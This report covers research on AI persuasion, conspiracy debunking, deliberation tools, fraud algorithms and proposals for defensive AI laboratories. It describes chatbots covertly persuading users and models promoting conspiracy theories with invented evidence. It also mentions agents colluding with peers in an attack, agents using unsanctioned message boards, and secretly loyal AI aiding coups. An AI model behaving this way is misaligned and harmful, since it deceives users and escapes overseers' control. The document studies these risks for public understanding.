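The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not produce a statistically significant improvement. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead and did no better than the coached debaters.

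The number of factual claims likely explains this. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also judged accuracy poorly, since the share of false claims had almost no relationship to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

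In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence. But about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. In the opinion experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

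### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation about politics. A company that wanted to influence an election would have to reach people who were using a chatbot for something else, such as planning a holiday. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this kind of persuasion on 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota.

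Participants first used a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

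Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on this question could be zero. Covert persuasion did have a small effect across a broader set of three questions.

The covert version had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics after five weeks to create more openings. Its messages were also weaker, with a median of 54 words about basic income per relevant conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Even people who saw the covert arguments changed their views much less than those in the open version.

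Part of the gap may come from timing. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests that much of the 21 points would also fade. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was about three times the overall figure, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. This comparison is only suggestive because these people were not a random group.

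A 1-point shift could still matter in a close election. If three million voters used such a chatbot, it would amount to 30,000 votes. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive subjects, where people have firmer views. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a determined company could train a model to persuade or let it argue more forcefully.

Either step would be easier to notice. Even the restrained version made users slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot is also less convincing when people think it is biased. A secret instruction has to affect what the chatbot writes, so outside auditors could send it the same questions every week and look for a change. This is a practical defence against the few companies whose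 chatbots reach most voters, and it requires no access to the companies' computers.

### Conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

AI's ability to produce relevant facts quickly can also help counter conspiracy theories. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons. MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) reports that conversations averaging 8.4 minutes reduced belief by about 20%, an effect that lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI claims they reviewed as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*.

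In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, attached a warning to it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers posted corrected data in September and still find a reduction of about 20%, with 2,044 people in the main analyses.

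Other experiments support the result, so it does not rest on the corrected dataset alone. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced it twice, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to the AI reduced these beliefs even when people thought it was human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a separate European team, found an effect on conspiracy beliefs about health.

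In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then removed possible causes one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers. The table shows how many points belief fell on a 0-to-100 scale in six of the experiment's versions.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies half as long | 13.8 |
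| Participants know the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. In a second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after a chat about another topic. A search engine or health service could therefore get much of the benefit without a long conversation.

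Most believers nevertheless kept their belief. In the second experiment, 23% of those who started on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side after the standard conversation. Participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, whereas someone who distrusts official information may never start such a conversation, the same limit that made covert persuasion weak.

### The same method used to mislead

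A chatbot can promote a conspiracy theory about as well as it can debunk one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a theory and randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when AI argued for the theory | Fall when AI argued against it |
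|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard safeguards | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

The standard safeguards made little difference, but a simple instruction to be accurate cut the harmful effect by roughly two thirds and left the useful effect almost intact. Sometimes the model started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In other cases it misled people by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which a fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would miss.

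A fourth experiment allowed newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro tried to promote the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations. GPT-5.2 did so in 21%, and people who talked to it believed the theory less afterward. Developers can therefore build a capable model that mostly refuses such requests, but in early 2026 most had not. Refusals also do not stop people who remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

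Two results suggest that the truth has an advantage. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Participants also wrote practice social media posts, and arguments against a theory changed what they were willing to share far more than arguments for it did. But the correction came immediately and from the researchers. A person misled by a political campaign would have to come across a correction, perhaps months later, and trust whoever made it.

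### AI-drafted statements of common ground

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help citizens reach decisions together. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who emphasised discussion as a route to mutual understanding. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in Britain.

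Members of a small group first write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second predicts how each member would rank them, based on that member's opinion. The system then uses these predicted rankings to run a simulated election and shows the group the winning statements. Members vote and write criticisms, and the system produces revised statements for another vote.

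Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The lead was modest, but the AI took seconds rather than the minutes people needed. Disagreement fell in groups that used the system but not in groups that talked without a mediator. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, gave similar results.

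The rule for counting the simulated votes is a political choice. Suppose three of five members rank statement A first and B second, while the other two rank B first and A last. A majority rule picks A, but a rule that protects the least satisfied member picks B, because nobody ranks it below second. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) presents this adjustable rule as an advantage because people can see and debate it. In the original study, the system first represented minorities in proportion to their size, then gave them extra weight after the round of criticism.

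Agreement is also a questionable goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's objection that Habermas did not want consensus to be the goal of discussion. A group can also agree on something false. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine does not inform its participants, so someone else has to supply the facts.

Participation may be the hardest part to expand. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A government that used such a system for a real decision could lose the participation of sceptics, whose doubts it most needs to hear.

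Catastrophic risks are also hard to discuss because few people have experienced a catastrophe. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let people write a story with AI about their own life during an imagined event. In an experiment about a cyberattack on satellites, writing made the danger feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), and raised support for protective policies by 0.54. In an experiment on cuts to science funding, the danger felt closer by almost the same amount, but support for funding rose by only 0.16. The method could help voters take a neglected risk seriously, but because the person who sets up the exercise chooses the event, it could also make an invented risk feel real.

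### Detecting synthetic media

People are poor at recognising AI-generated text, images and sound. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies, finds considerable uncertainty across all three. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) analysed 56 studies and found that average human accuracy was about 56%, little better than guessing.

Deepfake detectors do better in the laboratory than on real cases. The non-profit TrueMedia.org collected deepfakes that circulated in 2024 and used them to test detectors. In the results, published in 2025, openly available detectors performed 45% to 50% worse than on older test sets. Commercial products did better but still fell short of human forensic specialists. Detectors learn the traces that particular generators leave, so they tend to fail when a new generator appears. Compression on messaging apps can also erase the traces.

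A detector can do harm by passing a fake as genuine or by labelling genuine footage as fake. If it labels a real video of police violence as fake, the officers involved can use the result to deny what happened. The human rights organisation WITNESS therefore runs a service that passes difficult cases from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic specialists. Another approach is for the camera to add a digital signature that records where a photograph came from. This helps honest photographers show that their pictures are genuine, but a missing signature doesn't show that a photograph is fake, and a witness who fears arrest may not want a traceable file.

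### AI in human rights investigations and legal help

War crimes investigators often have more material than they can review. The Syrian Archive, a project of the Berlin organisation Mnemonic, has collected millions of videos and posts. It has worked with the computer vision project VFRAME, which trains software to spot particular cluster munitions. Few photographs of these munitions exist, so the developers also used computer-generated images and printed replicas for training. The software picks out videos that may show the munitions, and a person checks them. Missing a video is more serious than raising a false alarm, because a missed video may never reach a court, while a false alarm takes the investigator a few minutes to check.

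Satellites can image places that investigators cannot enter. In 2025, Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek published an automated method that compares radar images of Gaza over time to find damaged buildings. It detected 92.5% of the damage in United Nations reference data, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. It identified damage to about three fifths of Gaza's buildings after a year of war. The method uses statistics rather than a large AI model, which makes it easier for others to check. It can show that a building was damaged and roughly when, but not who was inside or whether the attack was lawful.

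Software can also help count people killed in armed conflict. In Colombia, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group used machine learning to match records of the same victim across more than 100 databases. The country's truth commission reported in 2022 that the conflict had killed at least 450,664 people between 1985 and 2018, and that the total could be as high as 800,000 with unrecorded deaths included. Giving such a wide range makes it harder for a government to dismiss the findings as falsely precise.

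AI tools for legal help have a worse record. A Stanford-led team tested AI research tools from two major legal publishers and found that they gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. The study appeared in 2025 but tested products from 2024, so current tools may do better. A tenant facing eviction probably cannot check citations as a lawyer can. In February 2025 the FTC finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one.

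In most of this work, the AI suggests where to look and a person with time and training decides. The people under investigation are usually soldiers and officials, who have power of their own. When a government uses AI to investigate its citizens, the investigator has more power than the people being investigated.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Bengio lists tracking fraud among the defensive uses of AI. The Netherlands tried this for years, and its effort became one of the worst known cases of harm involving an algorithm.

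The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checks later whether they were entitled to it. In 2013, news broke that criminal gangs had obtained benefits for people who did not live in the country, and politicians demanded tougher checks. That year, the authority began using a risk model that learned from past cases. The model scored each application, and officials examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International, the officials were not told why an application had scored highly. The model's factors included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

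The checks ruined families because of how the authority applied the law. If parents had made a small mistake in the paperwork or could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. Many owed tens of thousands of euros. Parents accused of intent or gross negligence could not get an ordinary repayment plan. Parents lost homes and jobs, and authorities took some of their children into care. When families asked for their files, some received pages that were almost completely blacked out.

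Warnings came years before the government acted. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families in 2017. Parents could appeal, but the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. In July 2020, the data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. That December, a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and in January 2021 Mark Rutte's government resigned. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

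The algorithm was only one of the causes. Officials had pursued parents harshly before 2013, and some investigations began with a tip about a childcare agency rather than a risk score. Even an unbiased model would have sent families into a process that punished a missing receipt as if it were fraud. But the model helped determine which families went through that process, and it used foreign nationality as a risk factor.

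Even a fairly accurate model would wrongly flag many people. Suppose 1% of 100,000 families commit fraud, and a model flags 80% of them along with 5% of honest families. It would flag 800 guilty families and 4,950 innocent ones. This might be acceptable if a flag led only to a request for a document. If the state stopped payments before investigating, almost 5,000 innocent families would lose their childcare.

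### The court ruling against SyRI

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch programme separate from the tax authority's model, though people often confuse the two. The ministry of social affairs ran it to find benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. When local and national agencies requested it, SyRI combined data about residents of a chosen area, such as their work, debts, housing, benefits and taxes, and produced a list of people to investigate. Agencies used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods.

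Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state over SyRI. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but objected that the state had not revealed the risk model or the factors it used, so neither the court nor the people on the list could check it. The state also did not tell people they were on the list. The judges saw a further risk that a system aimed at poor areas would discriminate unnoticed. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

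The state had argued that fraudsters would change their behaviour if they knew how the model worked. Bengio gives a similar reason for keeping research on defensive AI confidential. The ruling suggests a limit to that argument. A government may have to hide some details from the public, but if it also hides them from judges, nobody outside the government can check whether the defence violates the rights it is meant to protect.

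### Safeguards for tools that judge citizens

The two Dutch cases suggest four safeguards: a legal basis, notice, appeal and outside inspection. Each has to work in practice. SyRI had a legal basis, which parliament had approved with little debate, but the law set too few limits. A better law would name the data officials may use and the decisions a score may influence, and would forbid officials from stopping payments because of a score alone.

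Agencies should tell people that software has selected them and give the main reasons, early enough for them to correct a mistake. An appeal has to suspend the penalty and go to someone who can see the evidence and depart from a harsh rule. The Dutch parents could go to court, but for years the judges applied the same rule as the tax authority. Outside inspectors need access to the model, its data and its error rates for different groups. The AI Act's impact assessments could supply some of this information, but an agency that assesses its own tool may not look hard for faults.

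Amsterdam later tried to build a fair model, Smart Check, to help select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* described the attempt in 2025. The designers left out nationality and gender and used a model whose workings people could follow. They also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project. An early version wrongly flagged people with a foreign nationality more often than Dutch people, so the designers adjusted the training data. In a 2023 trial on real applications, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It was also no better than city staff at choosing whom to investigate. The city had measured these errors before relying on the model, and it abandoned the project.

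## Who would build and control defensive AI

Amsterdam could drop its welfare model because city staff did the job just as well. A government would find it much harder to give up an AI system that could defeat a superhuman rogue AI. Such a system would have to be at least as skilled as its opponent in cyberattacks, weapons and persuasion, so the people who controlled it could use those skills against a rival country or their own political opposition.

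Bengio calls research on defensive AI a "Plan B" in case regulation fails. Regulation will be weak in some countries, criminals will ignore it, and companies and armies may neglect safety to stay ahead. Much of his 2023 essay is about who should do the research.

### A network of independent laboratories

Bengio proposes several non-profit laboratories in different democracies. Governments would mostly fund them but would not run them. Their single mission would be to defend humanity safely against rogue AIs. He designed each feature to prevent a particular failure.

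| Feature | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Laboratories in several democracies | One country turns into a dictatorship, or one laboratory creates a rogue AI, and nobody else has a system strong enough to respond |
| Non-profit status | Investors push for market share, so a laboratory neglects safety or hides discoveries from the others |
| Independence from governments | A government uses the AI against its opponents, or a single authority makes the same mistake everywhere |
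| Public money, on terms that several governments negotiate together | One government attaches conditions that serve its own interests |
| A ban on seeking military or economic dominance | Other countries feel threatened and start an arms race |
| Sharing results within the network | One laboratory gets far ahead of the rest |
| Keeping results from outsiders | Criminals, or a rogue AI with internet access, study the defences and find ways around them |

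An umbrella organisation would set safety standards and might pool computing power and some of the money. Bengio wants to link it to a global institution such as the United Nations, so that a few rich countries do not hold all the power. As exceptions to secrecy, the laboratories would pass on safe discoveries in fields such as medicine, and would probably share some safety methods with every country, including dictatorships.

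Independence from governments would be the hardest feature to maintain. The laboratories would rely on government funding and work closely with governments' security services to deploy the defences. Joint funding would help, because if four governments each paid a quarter of every laboratory's budget, none could close a laboratory by withdrawing. But Bengio suggests pooling only part of the money, and a laboratory that relied mainly on its own government would be easier to pressure.

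Someone would also have to enforce the ban on seeking dominance, and inspectors would need access to laboratories that keep most of their work secret. Bengio calls for "multilateral checks and balances" but does not specify who would have which powers.

### Several safe systems against one rogue AI

Bengio mainly argues that because the laboratories would have shared their progress, a rogue AI from one of them would face several good AIs at least as capable and could not become the only dominant power. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, a short summary of the plan, he says that the plan depends on avoiding a single point of failure.

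The argument is strongest when the rogue AI comes from inside the network. Bengio assumed in 2023 that designers of rogue AIs outside it would use the latest published research, while the laboratories would have that research and their own secret advances. The most capable models now come from companies that keep many of their methods secret and test stronger models before releasing them. The network would therefore have to keep up with those companies' unpublished work too.

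Safety requirements could put developers of defensive AI at a disadvantage. Bengio notes that an AI that cannot act autonomously is safer but has far fewer commercial uses, so it would bring in less money for computing power. It might also respond more slowly, because people or other software would have to carry out its advice. Tests by Zhao and colleagues showed that mandatory checks on ordinary agents are expensive, so a company that skipped them could get ahead.

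One laboratory could also get far ahead of the others. If the laboratories exchange results once a month and AI then speeds up research tenfold, the leader could make as much progress between exchanges as it used to make in ten months. More frequent sharing would reduce the gap, but it would also make the laboratories' systems more alike.

Similar systems may fail together. In an invented example, each laboratory's system has a 10% chance of failing to stop a rogue AI. If the failures are independent, two systems both fail 1% of the time, and five all fail 0.001% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that every system has the same exploitable flaw, the chance that all of them fail rises to about 6% with two laboratories and 5% with five, so the three extra laboratories add little protection. The network would need to share warnings and test results quickly while keeping some training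 methods separate.

Safe systems might help a rogue AI if developers had trained both in similar ways. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face partly because they were inclined to help their peers. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this danger by having no goals, but no one has yet shown that it does.

Even reliable systems of equal ability would not guarantee a successful defence, because people would still have to install patches and test vaccines. Somebody would also have to decide whether a system had gone rogue, and laboratories in different countries might disagree, especially if the system belonged to one of their governments. The network would reduce the damage from one laboratory's mistake, but it would not guarantee protection against every rogue AI.

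### Secrecy and the encryption findings

Bengio compares the secrecy he wants to that of military research. A dispute in December 2026 showed some of the benefits and drawbacks of such secrecy. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the US government.

In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and did not name the affected algorithms. They now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum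 cryptography by mid-2027, instead of several years later.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. It also reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal it. It is unclear whether every company agreed to pause. The NSA has pushed back on reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 8 December 2026).

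Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for foundational work in cryptography, supports careful disclosure but not slower research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that companies should coordinate with security agencies and researchers when a discovery threatens systems in use, because people need time to assess and repair those systems. But cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attempts to break it. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

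The best evidence for her last point is that two companies found weaknesses independently. A third could do the same, so secrecy protects defenders only for a time. They still need that time, because organisations may take years to replace their encryption and an attacker could use a published method immediately.

Anthropic was more open about flaws that did not affect systems in use. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Bengio's laboratories could similarly publish by default, withhold details that would endanger people, and set a date for reviewing each secret.

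Secrecy has already made it harder for the public to judge the danger. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA separately called the discoveries "a significant threat". Both statements could be true, since a serious threat need not be immediate, but outsiders cannot check. Independent cryptographers with security clearance could examine the findings and tell the public whether the official description was fair.

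The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, so it could use a secret weakness for espionage before anyone repaired it. Bengio's laboratories would face a similar problem when they shared results with security services. Involving several countries would make it harder for one government to misuse a finding, but it would also give thieves more places to steal it from. If each of ten laboratories had an independent 5% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in a given year would be about 40%.

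### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather spread protection widely than choose a few guardians. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over them. His examples include vaccines, more secure software and Community Notes, which lets users of X add context to misleading posts. He also includes better indoor air, which a school can get from an air filter without having to trust a government or an AI company to keep protecting it.

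Buterin doubts that a balance between many AI systems would last. Ethereum's developers encourage people to run several independently written versions of its software so that a fault in one does not stop the whole network, but users tend to gather around the most popular version. AI laboratories might likewise all copy whichever method worked best, and their systems would then share its flaws.

Defensive acceleration works best for tools that are hard to turn into weapons. It works less well for a model that finds software flaws, because attackers can use it too. Free tools also don't reach everyone who needs them, as the schools with unpatched PaperCut servers showed. A reasonable compromise is to restrict a dangerous model for a time while giving everyone what it produces, such as software patches.

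Buterin accepts that defences may not be ready if superhuman AI arrives soon. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested legal liability and, if that was not enough, a way to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. The bodies could only approve all of the chips or none, so a country could not exempt itself. But the three bodies would hold enormous power, and they would need much the same checks as Bengio's laboratories.

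### Control by companies

Companies already decide who may use some defensive AI. Anthropic did so in Project Glasswing, and OpenAI took a similar approach with its Astra model in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged that the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and would at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

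This arrangement has a practical advantage over Bengio's network because the companies already have the models, computers and staff to give defenders access within days. But they choose their partners without a public mandate and can gain customers or political favour from the choice. Later that month, the news site Transformer ran an article by Jasper Jackson about OpenAI's decision to scrap another version, Astra 6.1. Its headline called this a good decision that OpenAI should not have been the one to make.

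### Control by governments

A government can overrule a company that puts profit ahead of safety. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He says the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis.

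VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but considers the government's handling of the encryption findings "smart, proactive thinking". Secret testing may well have prevented harm. But officials could also delay a model to help a favoured company or punish a critic, and nobody outside would know. A public record of each decision, with dangerous details removed, would let courts and legislators look for such abuse.

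The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

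The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court majority, however, accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

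The majority's concern is reasonable, since an army that relies on a model depends on whoever can change it. But the case also shows that a company's limits on military use can be weak when its customer is a government that can punish it. A government could also punish a publicly funded laboratory that refused to help it gain a military advantage. Courts offer some protection, though in this case they took months and disagreed with each other.

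### AI-enabled coups

Coups have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can stop one by refusing. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation, even in established democracies.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. The head of an AI project could make its systems secretly loyal to that person, so that military robots would pass their security tests and later help the project head seize power. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill in strategy, weapons design, hacking and persuasion to gain power step by step.

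Each route requires AI that is far more capable and more widely used than today's, so the evidence for the danger is indirect. An AI system could help overthrow a government while following its instructions perfectly, so the argument does not depend on misalignment in the usual sense. Better alignment could even make a coup easier if the system was aligned with the plotters.

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to set and enforce rules against such misuse, have their systems audited for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They want governments to define how officials may use advanced AI, supervise the leading projects closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. That way, if one supplier's military robots had a secret loyalty, the army would have others that did not.

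Bengio's network would meet some of these conditions, since several laboratories would have similar systems and no laboratory would belong to a single government. But a director with secret access to superhuman AI would be just as dangerous in a non-profit as in a company. Auditors would need full access to the training data and the model, which conflicts with strict secrecy. The laboratories could require several people to approve sensitive uses, and could keep records that no single person could alter. Inspectors from other member countries could check those records, and the public could see a summary.

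### LawZero and the 2023 plan

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. In *Introducing LawZero*, he says it will put safety before commercial goals and reduce dangers including algorithmic bias, deliberate misuse and loss of human control. Its mission therefore covers both present harm and catastrophic risk, whereas the 2023 laboratories were to work only on defence against rogue AI.

Donors initially funded LawZero, which had US$30 million at its launch and more than US$35 million after a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that the Canadian and German governments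 had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars.

*Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that LawZero will use the money to expand its research team, open a Berlin office and secure computing power in Canada through the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

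| | Bengio's plan in 2023 | LawZero in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Several independent ones | One organisation, with a Berlin office planned |
| Money | Mostly from governments, which negotiate the terms together | Donors at first, then a commitment from two governments |
| Legal form | Non-profit and non-governmental | Non-profit and non-governmental |
| Research results | Mostly confidential | Main designs and proofs published |
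| Outside coordination | An umbrella organisation linked to a global body | Its own board and advisory council |

The commitment is large for a young non-profit but small compared with its competitors' resources. Investors put more than 100 times as much into generative AI in 2023 alone. A Berlin office would not provide the independence that Bengio wanted, because it would share a board and probably a research programme with Montreal. A basic flaw in Scientist AI would probably affect the work of both offices.

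In January, LawZero (2026) named a six-member board. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs it. The other members are former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar; historian Yuval Noah Harari; Valérie Pisano, who runs Mila, the Quebec institute where LawZero began; John Rose, a former head of Rolls-Royce; and Bengio. Former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven was the first member of a separate advisory council, which former New Zealand prime minister Jacinda Ardern later joined. Council members are unpaid, according to LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand*.

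These people bring experience and standing, and none of them represents shareholders. But the board has to raise money as well as guard the mission, and Bengio both sits on it and directs the research. The January announcement describes no outside body that can inspect LawZero or stop a project. Such a body matters less while LawZero publishes its work and has no dangerous system, but LawZero should have one before it builds anything powerful enough to need secrecy.

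The funding also makes the rule against national advantage somewhat harder to keep. Riehl reports that LawZero chose non-profit status partly to insulate itself from governments. Yet Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the investment as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity" and build AI "on Canadian terms". These aims fall far short of seeking dominance, and governments have to justify their spending to voters. Still, Canada and Germany may expect economic benefits that Bengio's plan would have the laboratories share with everyone.

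### The call to leave frontier companies

LawZero also needs experienced researchers, most of whom work for the companies that Bengio criticises. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), he urged them to leave. He argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with getting the next model ready to ship. He also did not expect governments to regulate in time.

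Bengio wrote that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently quit Anthropic and described colleagues there as almost resigned to the race. Coxon said they tried to make their own work safe even if they thought there was a decent chance that everything would spiral out of control.

Bengio concedes that there are good reasons to stay, above all employees' access to information and resources. That access can let them see problems early. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards for months before the public knew. California's whistleblower law protects some employees who report a serious danger. If the most cautious people left, those who remained might be quicker to dismiss a warning.

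Staying at an AI company helps only if the employee can change something there. Someone who can delay a release or would be among the first to see a failed safety test has a strong reason to stay. Someone whose safety work mainly makes the next model easier to sell has less reason, particularly if the company would struggle to replace them. Bengio is also recruiting for his own organisation, but it is still small, so most people who took his advice to leave would have to find work elsewhere.

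Departures could weaken company control and strengthen independent laboratories, as Bengio wants, but in the short term they would not change who has the most capable models. In the letter, he recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control, and that the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. He says LawZero has a plan to secure billions of dollars more. Without that money and other laboratories to work with, its researchers would be checking systems that companies and governments still controlled.
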